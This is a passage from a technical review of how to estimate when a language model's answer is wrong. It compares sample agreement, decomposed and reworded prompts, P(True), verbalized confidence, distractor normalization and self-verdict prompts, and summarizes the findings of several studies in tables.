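For a user, it matters more how many unanimous answers are wrong. Arana and colleagues' figure was 9.5%, but *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers with unanimous samples were wrong. Much of this difference could come from the difficulty of the questions. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *u* the share of its right answers that are unanimous, and *w* the share of its wrong answers that are unanimous. The error rate among unanimous answers is then

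(1 − *a*)*w* / [(1 − *a*)*w* + *au*].

Arana and colleagues' counts give *a* = 0.81, *u* = 0.91 and *w* = 0.40, which produce the 9.5% error rate among unanimous answers. If *u* and *w* stayed the same on harder questions, this rate would be 30% for a model that is right half the time and 64% for one that is right 20% of the time. A rule that works well on easy questions can therefore fail on hard ones, even if the model is no more likely to repeat its mistakes.

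### What a better formula could add

Xue and colleagues' ceiling experiment suggests that a better measure of agreement could gain little more from the same samples. The best existing measures performed nearly as well as a neural network trained on the entailment matrix.

The experiment tested Llama-2-13b-chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct on TriviaQA and on SQuAD, a set of general-knowledge questions. Each matrix was built by comparing ten answers drawn at temperature 1, and GPT-4 judged whether the low-temperature answers were right. The result held for both AUROC and the area under the rejection-accuracy curve.

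The Elkie Brooks case shows why so little is left to gain. The matrix records whether the answers match but not their content. Nine answers of "Elkie Brooks" and one of "Chris Rea" give essentially the same matrix as nine of "Chris Rea" and one of "Elkie Brooks", so any formula that uses only the matrix, however it is trained, has to give both sets the same score.

The ceiling's exact height is less certain. A larger network, or one trained on more labelled data, might find patterns that this one missed. The comparison also uses whichever existing measure did best in each combination, and a user without labelled questions wouldn't know which to choose. All three models date from 2023 or 2024, and the answers were short. A long answer might contain several claims on which the samples agree to different degrees.

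The matrix also leaves out useful evidence, such as the low-temperature answer that the system would give, answers to a differently worded prompt and answers from another model. Xue and colleagues found that adding a second model's answers raised the ceiling.

### Fifty samples on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest direct test of agreement on difficult questions. Ding analysed the coursework of 53 graduate students, who drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1 from three models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, for a total of 265,000 samples. Half of the work used GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. The other half used AIME, a mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Each student wrote their own prompts and compared two models or two styles of prompt on the same questions.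 On average, 2.5 students covered each question under each condition.

Ding used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how the plurality share related to whether the most common answer was right. This correlation is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they always rise together. The correlation was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, ranging from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

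Ding calls these correlations weak, but they are slightly stronger than they look, because even a perfect signal can't reach a correlation of 1 when each answer is either right or wrong. The maximum is 0.87 when half the answers are right and the signal has no ties. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* and found that agreement had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85, which is poor to fairly good, depending on the model and the questions.

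The table gives Ding's results on GPQA. "Chain of thought" means that the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step before answering. The chain-of-thought row comes from a separate comparison, on partly different questions.

| Model | Mean agreement | Majority answer right | Agreement of 0.8 or more | Wrong among those | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.76 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 |
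| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.82 | 52% | 62% | 36% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, chain of thought | 0.79 | 58% | 59% | 28% | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.89 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 0.20 |

Samples from GPT-4.1, the top tier of the family, agreed with each other most, but the model was no more accurate than the mini model. An entry is one runner's 50 samples for one question. GPT-4.1's agreement reached 0.8 on 77% of entries, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. Withholding answers with agreement below 0.8 would remove 23% of GPT-4.1's answers but reduce its error rate only from 52% to 48%. For the mini model with chain of thought, the same threshold would remove 41% of answers and reduce the error rate from 42% to 28%. Ding suggests that post-training may have concentrated GPT-4.1's probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test this explanation.

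Many of these errors also recurred across runners. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, 28% of the questions produced a confident error for every runner who tried them, and 50% did so for at least one. The 28% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because often only two or three people tried a question, and students on the same course may have shared code.

The study is also limited because some GPQA questions appear to be ambiguous or to have the wrong answer marked as correct, which inflates the count of confident errors. The model versions weren't recorded either, so Ding repeated part of the comparison with fixed versions, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (0.89 against 0.82), and both models were right 48% of the time. But the difference in rank correlation was small and could easily be due to chance.

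The main study didn't include models trained to reason at length. A check on three newer Claude models, which do reason before answering, found a similar pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement, and 36% of its high-agreement answers were wrong, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The check used only 48 questions, and the two models' overall accuracy differed by about two questions.

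### Preferences for a position or an answer

Ding also tested whether some of the agreement on GPQA came from the order of the options. He took 48 questions, shuffled the options twice, and drew 50 samples for each order. The most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions with GPT-4.1-mini, and for 56% with GPT-4.1. Even after shuffling, both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for an even spread. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

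Sampled answers can therefore agree because of an option's position rather than its content. A system can easily control for this by shuffling the options before each sample and comparing the content of the chosen options instead of their letters. A preference for a position will then show up as disagreement.

A preference for a particular wrong answer is harder to detect. Zhang, Tang and colleagues measured how much of the agreement on wrong answers such a preference could explain. For each question, they used some of the runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer. They then simulated another run by drawing every sample independently at those rates. In runs where the majority was wrong, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the observed agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. In a further experiment, they sampled five open models under one fixed procedure, and the simulation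 reproduced nearly all of the agreement on both sets.

When a model's odds of giving each answer are fixed, more samples make the estimate of those odds more exact but can't show which answer is correct. This is also why a system can safely stop sampling early. In Ding's data, a rule that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed used about 20 samples per question instead of 50, with no increase in the error rate of the majority answer.

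The unexplained agreement on AIME may come from the prompts. Suppose one runner's prompt usually leads the model to answer 12 and another's usually leads it to answer 15. The answers within each run then mostly agree, but pooling the runs spreads the estimated odds more evenly, so the simulation predicts too little agreement. When Zhang, Tang and colleagues allowed the odds to vary from run to run, the simulation accounted for more than the whole gap. The data can't confirm this explanation, because the open models differed from GPT-4.1 in type and sampling procedure. But if the wording of a prompt can change which wrong answer a model gives most often, changing the prompt may expose errors that resampling misses.

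### Breaking a question into steps

In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce Disagreement-Based Abstention, which asks the same model a question in two ways. One prompt contains the original question. The other breaks it into simpler questions whose answers lead to the final one. If the two final answers differ in meaning, the system abstains.

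In one example, GPT-5.1 was asked directly when work began on the second longest road tunnel in the world, and it answered 2002. When the question was split in two, the model first named the Yamate Tunnel and then gave the correct year, 1992. One version of the method shows the model all the smaller questions at once, while another presents them one at a time, without the original question, so that the model can't jump from the original wording to a familiar answer.

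They tested nine models on 1,433 questions from six sets that require several linked facts. The rule caught many more errors than a majority vote over seven answers to the direct prompt. For GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, one of the harder sets, the vote caught 5% of the wrong answers and the decomposed comparison caught 59%. However, the vote was very lenient because it released any answer that appeared at least four times out of seven. A fairer comparison uses the number of matching answers as a score, with no fixed cutoff. The table shows AUROC for the four models on which Madhwal and colleagues made that comparison, averaged over three sets.

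| Model | Seven answers to the direct prompt | Direct answer against decomposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The decomposed comparison is much better for Llama, slightly better for the two Qwen models and slightly worse for Gemini. Its lead for Qwen3-8B is larger on abstain F1 (0.92 against 0.83), but F1 is a poor guide here because the model is wrong so often on these questions that a system that always abstained would score about 0.94.

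The comparison can also withhold many right answers. On MuSiQue, the published ratios imply that it withholds about 16% of GPT-5.1's right answers but over 60% of Qwen3-8B's, because a small model often fails to repeat a correct first answer.

The method is also not entirely self-contained, because Madhwal and colleagues checked every breakdown by hand so that the second prompt always contained a sound plan. When they had Qwen2.5-72B write the breakdowns instead, 103 of the 120 they inspected were valid. The version that shows all the smaller questions at once used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, compared with 6.5 times for repeated sampling.

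Disagreement between a model's direct and decomposed answers is a better reason to abstain than to switch answers. When GPT-5.1's two answers differed, both were wrong in 67% of cases, and only the decomposed answer was right in 15%. Breaking up the question often showed that the model was guessing, without supplying the missing fact.

The method can't catch an error that the model reaches by both routes. If a model has learned a false date for an event, it will usually give the same false date when asked a simpler question about that event. GPT-5.1 answered 35% of the questions in CRAG, another of the six sets, incorrectly, and the comparison caught only 40% of those errors. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the released answers were still wrong.

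### Rewording the question

Rewording a question is a milder change, and it works for questions that have no steps to separate. Kim and colleagues used it to sort the errors of a Gemma and a Llama model. They asked each question in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and five sampling settings, without adding hints. If any combination produced the right answer, they called the original error a "semantic illusion". If none did, and the model never expressed uncertainty, they called it a "confabulation". Farquhar and colleagues use that word for almost the opposite, errors that change arbitrarily from sample to sample.

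The labels depend on which paraphrases the researchers try. However many fail, another might still show that the model can give the right answer. In practice, about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same classification as all 30.

Rewording a question can help even if it doesn't produce the right answer, since any disagreement could lead a system to abstain. But the effect may be small. Among questions where some rewording corrected the error, typically only 17% of the paraphrases got a right answer with Gemma and 13% with Llama. If each paraphrase independently has a 15% chance of producing the right answer, a single one will usually fail, while ten will produce it at least once about 80% of the time.

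Even then, the wrong answer would usually keep its majority. If the other paraphrases all produced the same mistake, agreement across the wordings would be about 0.85, and a system with a threshold of 0.8 would still give the wrong answer. The researchers could recognize the rare right answer because they had the answer key, but a working system would see only that one or two answers out of ten differed from the rest. To catch such errors, it would need a stricter threshold, and it would then also withhold right answers when one bad paraphrase had lowered the agreement.

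Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations and found that errors that persisted under every rewording were the hardest to correct, even when the model received outside information. Signals from the model's internal states detected these errors better than signals from its output, but a user with black-box access can't read those states.

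## The model's own estimate that its answer is true

A system could show a model a question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true, instead of measuring agreement among the model's answers. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, so a model might recognize a mistake that it would still make when answering.

### P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduces P(True), a measure of a model's own estimate that its answer is true. The model first answers a question, such as who the first president of the United States was. A second prompt repeats the question, presents the model's answer, and asks whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to "(A)" as its next token.

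"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), a model's estimate of the probability that its own answer is true, in models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, programming and other tasks. When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 0.5, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Without examples in the prompt, however, most values lay near 0.5 and matched accuracy poorly. Adding twenty examples corrected much of this, but it improved calibration more than AUROC, which measures how well the values rank right answers above wrong ones. It would therefore help less in a system that mainly needs to rank its answers.

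Models also tended to rate their own answers as plausible. Models of every size were more accurate at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. Kadavath and colleagues tried a prompt that also lists five of the model's sampled answers, so that it can compare them. For a question about the third president, for example, the prompt lists James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, and the model judges whether "James Monroe" is right. This improved P(True) on tasks with short answers but helped less on tasks with long ones.

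A user with black-box access can't compute P(True), because it is a token probability. Using only text, the user can instead ask the model repeatedly whether its answer is true and count the verdicts, or ask it to write down a probability.

### Counting "True" verdicts

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Just Ask for Calibration*, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 the same kind of true-or-false question repeatedly and used the share of "True" responses as the confidence score. If the model samples at temperature 1 from its full probability distribution, this share estimates P(True).

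With ten queries, the share of "True" verdicts can take only eleven values, and the scale is coarsest where an abstaining system most needs detail. If one answer has a P(True) of 0.95 and another 0.99, there is a 54% chance that both will get ten "True" verdicts out of ten and the system won't be able to distinguish them.

An interface's sampling settings can hide the model's uncertainty. Tian and colleagues sampled from Anthropic's early Claude models with the default setting, which considered only the most likely tokens that together made up 70% of the probability. Under that setting, a model with a P(True) of 0.75 would answer "True" every time. At temperature 0, so would a model with any P(True) above 0.5.

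Tian and colleagues' results suggest that such ties were common even with GPT-3.5, for which they did not cut off the less likely tokens. They tried to correct each signal by raising its probabilities to a power and rescaling them, which changes intermediate values but leaves 0 and 1 unchanged. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, this correction reduced the calibration error of written probabilities from 0.234 to 0.084. The error of the "True" share fell only from 0.312 to 0.309, as expected if most of the shares were 0 or 1.

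### A probability written as text

The other substitute is verbalized confidence. In Tian and colleagues' simplest prompt, the model gives, in one reply, its best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is correct. They also tried asking for the probability in a second message, asking for several guesses with a probability for each, and letting the model choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely".

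Xiong and colleagues tested similar prompts on five models, including GPT-4, and added two of their own. In self-probing, the model receives its answer in a new conversation and estimates how likely it is to be correct. The method is based on the observation that people often spot errors more easily in someone else's work. In the multi-step version, the model gives a confidence value for each step of its reasoning, and the system multiplies the values. This penalizes longer solutions even if they are equally reliable. Five steps at 0.95 each give 0.77, and ten give 0.60.

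These signals do not all measure the same thing:

| Signal | What the prompt asks for | What the number reflects |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | A true-or-false verdict on an answer | The model's probability for the "True" option |
| Share of "True" verdicts | The same verdict, many times | An estimate of P(True), with sampling error |
| One-stage probability | An answer and its probability together | A number written straight after the model's own answer |
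| Two-stage probability | An answer, then its probability in the next message | A number written when the model looks back at its answer |
| Self-probing | A probability for an answer shown in a new conversation | A judgement made without the conversation that produced the answer |
| Several guesses | A list of answers with a probability for each | How the model divides its confidence among rivals it sees together |

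P(True) comes directly from the model's predictions, whereas a written probability is generated text. A model could put a probability of 0.6 on "True" and still write "95%". Xiong and colleagues suggest that models may be imitating how people express confidence, which might explain the mismatch, since people who answer questions usually sound sure of themselves.

### Early comparisons with agreement

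Cole and colleagues compared P(True) with repetition on PaLM in 2023. Their prompt listed ten of the model's sampled answers and asked whether its low-temperature answer was true. On the clear questions from Natural Questions, P(True) did much worse than repetition on AUROC (0.712 against 0.830), coverage at 80% accuracy (9.0% against 45.4%) and calibration error (0.242 against 0.103).

Both signals were computed for the same answers to the same questions, so the difference in coverage must come from the signals. Coverage was so low that many of the answers PaLM rated most likely to be true must have been wrong. The prompt also contained the samples used to measure repetition, so PaLM could in principle have counted the matches itself, but its verdict was a worse guide to correctness than a simple count.

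This result comes from a 2022 model and uses token probabilities. A black-box version that counted sampled verdicts would add sampling error to an already weak signal.

Tian and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about written probabilities. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 on TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA, and compared written probabilities with what they call the model's conditional probability. Token probabilities were unavailable for most of the models, so they estimated the conditional probability as the share of ten samples that matched the most common answer. Their comparison is therefore between written probabilities and sampled agreement.

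The table gives their results for GPT-3.5. "Error" is calibration error, where lower is better. "Area" is the area under a curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better.

| Signal | TriviaQA error | TriviaQA area | SciQ error | SciQ area | TruthfulQA error | TruthfulQA area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.140 | 0.869 | 0.256 | 0.752 | 0.451 | 0.418 |
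| Share of "True" verdicts | 0.164 | 0.826 | 0.312 | 0.677 | 0.470 | 0.384 |
| Written probability, one guess | 0.068 | 0.879 | 0.234 | 0.744 | 0.389 | 0.545 |
| Written probability, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.896 | 0.065 | 0.763 | 0.203 | 0.455 |

The share of "True" verdicts was the worst signal in every column. Written probabilities had the smallest calibration errors, especially when the model had to consider four guesses. On TruthfulQA, however, asking for four guesses instead of one cut the calibration error by almost half but also reduced the area. The probabilities were closer to the model's actual accuracy but less useful for selecting answers.

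The areas also depend on how accurate the answers are, and the answers differed between rows. The agreement method gives the most common of ten answers, while the "True" method judges a single sampled answer, which is probably right less often.

Across all five models and three question sets, the written probability for one guess had a larger area than agreement in 8 of 15 comparisons. Four of those eight were on TruthfulQA, where Claude 1 was the only exception. Agreement is least useful on TruthfulQA because the samples often share a misconception. Both GPT models chose much less confident phrases for TruthfulQA than for ordinary trivia, so a model may show some doubt about a question that invites a misconception even when its answers agree. But this doubt was a weak guide, since the area for GPT-4 was only 0.622.

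Having the model reason step by step before stating its confidence did not improve calibration. Confidence stated in phrases was better calibrated than confidence stated in numbers only when Tian and colleagues used labelled questions to measure how often answers with each phrase were right.

### High, round numbers

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Xiong and colleagues found that models mostly wrote probabilities between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. If a model uses only 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100, a threshold can separate its answers in only four places. Accuracy at each level was also much lower than the stated probability. Better prompts reduced this overconfidence, but it was still difficult to predict which answers were wrong.

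P(True) scores can cluster in the same way, despite their finer scale. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, computed P(True) for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions and found that in a third of all pairs of questions, both had exactly the same score. About a quarter of the wrong answers had the top score, so any threshold low enough to release an answer would have released those too.

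Xiong and colleagues combine stated confidence with agreement between samples. They draw several answers, each with its own stated confidence, and divide the total confidence of the samples that match the main answer by the total for all samples. When the stated values are all high, the score differs little from plain agreement. For example, if three of five samples match, plain agreement is 0.6. If those three each state 100% and the other two each state 80%, the combined score is 0.65, and if the figures are reversed it is 0.55.

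Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested this combination with P(True) as the weight. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models, the weighting raised the AUROC of agreement only slightly, from 0.750 to 0.761 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.748 to 0.755 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When four small open models answered trivia questions, it lowered the AUROC every time.

### Confidence in any plausible answer

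A high stated confidence may also depend little on the particular answer. Wang and Stengel-Eskin asked GPT-4.1 how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered 2, though the correct answer is 3. When asked separately about its answer, it gave a confidence of 100%, but it also gave 100% for 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 9 years, and 80% for 5 and 10.

They call this suggestibility. When a model has learned little about a topic, a claim's appearance in the prompt may itself act as evidence for the claim. In support, they found that a model's total confidence across a set of competing answers tended to be higher on questions it got wrong than on those it got right.

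*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports the same kind of inconsistency on multiple-choice questions. Only one of the four options can be right, so the model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. On average across the models, the total was above 100% with every method tested.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured how well stated confidence separates a right answer from a tempting wrong one. They asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to rate either the reference answer or another model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, the right answer got only 0.056 more confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. It got more confidence than the wrong answer in 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. If ties count as half, stated confidence picked the right answer 55% of the time, barely better than chance.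 The models did reject absurd answers, giving an average confidence of 0.183 to answers that belonged to other questions.

Stated confidence did better at its usual task, with an average AUROC of 0.702 when the models rated their own answers across different questions. The two figures come from different sets of answers, but together they suggest that stated confidence reflects how familiar the question is more than whether the answer is right. It is therefore still useful for deciding which questions to abstain on, but much less useful for choosing between two candidate answers.

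*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers an explanation based on the internal workings of models. The study replaced a model's answer with others in four ways, and the model's stated confidence fell by similar amounts each time. It concludes that the components that produce the stated confidence respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct.

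### Normalizing against rival answers

Wang and Stengel-Eskin correct for suggestibility by having the model write rival answers, which they call distractors, and rate each one in a separate query. If the topic inflates the model's confidence in every answer by about the same factor, dividing by the total removes the inflation. With *c₀* as the confidence in the main answer and *cᵢ* as the confidence in rival *i*, the normalized confidence is

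*c₀* / max(1, *c₀* + Σ *wᵢcᵢ*).

The weight *wᵢ* is close to 1 for a distinct rival that contradicts the main answer. An entailment model lowers the weight if the rival repeats another rival or is compatible with the main answer. In one example, "a jar of pickles" and "a jar of pickled gherkins" each get a weight of about one half. Taking the maximum with 1 leaves the original confidence unchanged when the model assigns low confidence to the rivals.

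In the Mufti example, the weights are all close to 1. Eight answers, including the main one, have a confidence of 1.00 and two have 0.80, so the total is 8 × 1.00 + 2 × 0.80 = 9.6. The main answer's normalized confidence is 1.00/9.6, or about 0.10. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would give the wrong answer if it used the original confidence of 1.00, but would abstain if it used the normalized one.

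The correct answer, 3, would have received the same score. Normalization shows that the model's confidence doesn't distinguish between the answers, but it does not identify the correct one. The score also depends on the number of rivals. With only five, it could not have fallen below about 0.17 in this case, so a threshold chosen for one number of rivals doesn't suit another. If the model is highly confident in a wrong answer, its confidence in the rivals is near zero, and the wrong answer keeps its high score.

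The model has to rate the rival answers separately. If it sees them all in one prompt, it can use arithmetic to make the probabilities add up to 1, which hides the inconsistency that the method relies on. This is the main difference from Tian and colleagues' prompt, which asks for several guesses together.

The full method, DINCO, averages the normalized confidence with the agreement among sampled answers. The table shows the results on SimpleQA. Each of the last five signals had a budget of ten samples, guesses or rivals, which DINCO split into five samples and five rivals.

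| Signal | GPT-4.1 calibration error | GPT-4.1 AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash calibration error | Gemini 2.5 Flash AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), with token probabilities | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| Written probabilities for ten guesses | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Agreement | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| Normalized confidence, text only | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| DINCO, text only | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
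| DINCO, with token probabilities | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |

Among the signals that need only text, DINCO had the smallest calibration error for both models, but plain agreement ranked the answers better, by a wide margin for GPT-4.1. Agreement alone would therefore have been better for deciding which answers to withhold, and DINCO for giving a reader a realistic probability.

Normalization did improve ranking in another experiment, with four small open models on TriviaQA. It raised the average AUROC of written probabilities from 0.748 to 0.824, compared with 0.772 for agreement. But that experiment used token probabilities to search for rival answers the model was likely to give, while the text-only version asked the model for a list. The questions and models also differed, so the results don't show whether better rivals would close the gap.

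### How the wording of the request changes the number

A model's stated confidence depends on how the user asks for it. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model in situations where it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. Tian and colleagues had earlier found that numbers were at least as good as words, but they tested different models on ordinary questions, so neither format is reliably better.

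The scale and wording of the prompt can also affect the confidence a model states. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage) and the word used ("probability", "confidence" or "certainty"), and found that verbalized confidence was not very robust to these changes, although larger models were more consistent.

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on whether the answer is presented as its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compared models' confidence in the same answer when it appeared as their own and when it came from the user. For a small Qwen3 model on GSM8K, written confidence was 10 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as its own, and P(True) was 36 points higher. This supports Xiong and colleagues' idea of presenting the answer in a new conversation, though doing so may not remove the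 bias entirely. Kim and Kang did not tell their models who had written the answers, and the models still gave their own wrong answers 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answers.

The wording of a correct answer also affected confidence. On TriviaQA, which lists several accepted versions of each answer, Kim and Kang's models gave the standard version 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. That is twice the average difference in confidence between a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Shortening or rewriting an answer before asking the model about it could therefore change the score more than a factual error would.

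Kim and Kang's main experiment helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether written confidence is better than token probabilities. They kept each answer and its written confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. Token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for written confidence. A paper's conclusion about which is better could therefore depend on which text came before the answer, a detail the paper might not mention.

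This also weakens the case for replacing token probabilities with written confidence. Kim and Kang argue that a system judging its own answers should read the token probabilities in the prompt that produced those answers, and written confidence was the worse signal on average in that comparison. They did not test closed models or models that reason before they answer. They advise setting the threshold for any such signal under the prompt that the system will use.

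### Stated confidence in current models

Newer models' confidence scores still cluster near the top of the scale. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 on tasks where they had to gather evidence before answering. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost every answer a score of 90 or more. Its scores averaged about 98, but about 82% of its answers were right. A threshold of 90 would therefore release nearly all its answers, including most of the wrong ones.

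Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its scores more widely. In the easier of two conditions, its answers in the top band had an average confidence of 94.5 and were right 94.8% of the time. It was mildly overconfident when the evidence was harder to find. The exact figures depend on the grading, which was partly provisional, but many confident errors remained under every scoring in the study.

Overconfidence can be much greater on hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis. On average, it stated a 61.7% chance of resolving each one, but it resolved 10.3% of them. The mean squared error of its forecasts was 0.351, whereas forecasting 10.3% for every conjecture would have scored about 0.09. The model was predicting whether it could solve a problem, not judging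 whether a factual answer was true, so the result shows only that a very capable model can still misjudge its own limits.

The usefulness of stated confidence also varies by subject. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) tested 33 leading models on MMLU and found that their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones best in applied professional subjects and worst in formal reasoning and natural science. Xiong and colleagues found professional knowledge especially difficult for 2023 models, so that earlier pattern may no longer hold.

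Some models overstate their confidence and others understate it. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to identify the author of a text and state their confidence. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 43%, while the Claude models tended to understate their confidence. Of all DeepSeek's answers, 5.1% named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence, compared with 0.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Accepting only answers with at least 80% confidence would therefore admit more than ten times as many wrong names from DeepSeek as from either Claude model.

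## Asking the model for a verdict on its own answer

When a model outputs a confidence of 80%, the system still has to decide whether that is high enough to give the answer. A reflection prompt leaves this decision to the model. In the simplest form, which Feng and colleagues adapted from the P(True) experiments, the prompt shows the model its answer followed by "The above answer is: A. True B. False", and the system abstains if the model picks B.

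The prompt is nearly the same as the one for P(True), but a user with black-box access sees only the chosen letter. At temperature 0, answers with a P(True) of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore get the same verdict. The cut-off is fixed at about 0.5, and a user who needs fewer errors can't raise it to 0.95. They could ask whether the answer is "certainly true", but without labelled questions they wouldn't know how far this moved the cut-off.

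### Six ways to ask

| Form | What the prompt contains | When the system abstains |
|---|---|---|
| True or false | The question, the answer, and "The above answer is: A. True B. False" | The model picks B |
| More information | The question and "Do you need more information to answer this question? (Yes or No)" | The model answers "Yes" |
| None of the above | The question with one extra option | The model picks the extra option |
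| Generate and match | The question without its options; then the options and "Does the proposed answer exist in the options?" | The model answers "No" |
| "Are you sure?" | A challenge to the answer, with no new evidence | The model withdraws or changes its answer |
| Permission | The question, with "I don't know" as an allowed answer | The model uses it |

The model judges different things under these prompts. Feng and colleagues' version of the request for more information doesn't include the model's answer, so the model judges only the question. With "none of the above," it judges the options. One of the options on an ordinary test is always correct, so a model that picks "none of the above" has failed to recognize the right answer.

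Generate and match can also withhold right answers and release wrong ones. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about how the current in a wire compares with the current in the LED lamp it feeds. A model that can't see the options might correctly write "equal" but fail to match it to the option "the same", so the system withholds a right answer. If the model wrongly writes "more", it finds a matching option and the system releases the error. The method can only catch wrong answers that aren't among the options, and test writers usually choose wrong options that people are likely to give.

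### Prompts compared with other signals

Feng and colleagues tested these methods on Mistral-7B, LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), all models from 2023. They used MMLU, Knowledge Crosswords, the commonsense test HellaSwag, and a task of naming the propaganda technique in a news article. They grouped the methods into four types and averaged abstain accuracy over models and question sets.

| Type | Examples | Mean abstain accuracy |
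|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A threshold on token probabilities or stated confidence | 0.595 |
| Training | A trained verifier, or fine-tuning the model to abstain | 0.576 |
| Consistency | Agreement among five answers; none of the above | 0.553 |
| Prompting | True or false; more information; generate and match | 0.475 |

The prompts did slightly worse than tossing a coin for each question, which would score 0.5 on average because it would release half of the right answers and withhold half of the wrong ones.

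But the averages are somewhat unfair to prompting. The calibration methods and sampled agreement used thresholds that Feng and colleagues had chosen on labelled questions to maximize abstain accuracy, while the prompts had no threshold. On Knowledge Crosswords, never answering would have scored nearly 0.9 for Mistral-7B, but generate and match let through about 89% of the model's answers and scored 0.193. Some of the gap between the types therefore comes from where each method's cut-off falls rather than how well its signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

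A better test is whether the verdict withholds a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. The published scores are detailed enough to work this out for the true-or-false prompt:

| Model and questions | Abstain accuracy | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 0.495 | 47% | 46% |
| LLaMA2-70B, MMLU | 0.529 | 46% | 51% |
| ChatGPT, MMLU | 0.630 | 29% | 44% |
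| Mistral-7B, HellaSwag | 0.477 | 42% | 42% |
| LLaMA2-70B, HellaSwag | 0.560 | 39% | 51% |
| ChatGPT, HellaSwag | 0.701 | 17% | 44% |

Mistral-7B's verdicts had almost no relation to whether its answers were right. LLaMA2-70B, with ten times as many parameters, did only slightly better. ChatGPT did much better than either, but following its verdicts on MMLU still meant withholding 29% of its right answers to catch 44% of the wrong ones. On the same questions, sampled agreement had an abstain accuracy of 0.743, compared with 0.630 for the verdicts.

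The hidden cut-off can vary widely between models, as the requests for more information show. On MMLU, LLaMA2-70B produced such a request on about 2% of the questions and ChatGPT on about 44%, although ChatGPT was more accurate (about 70% against 59%). ChatGPT's requests also predicted its errors poorly, since abstaining on those questions would withhold 43% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones.

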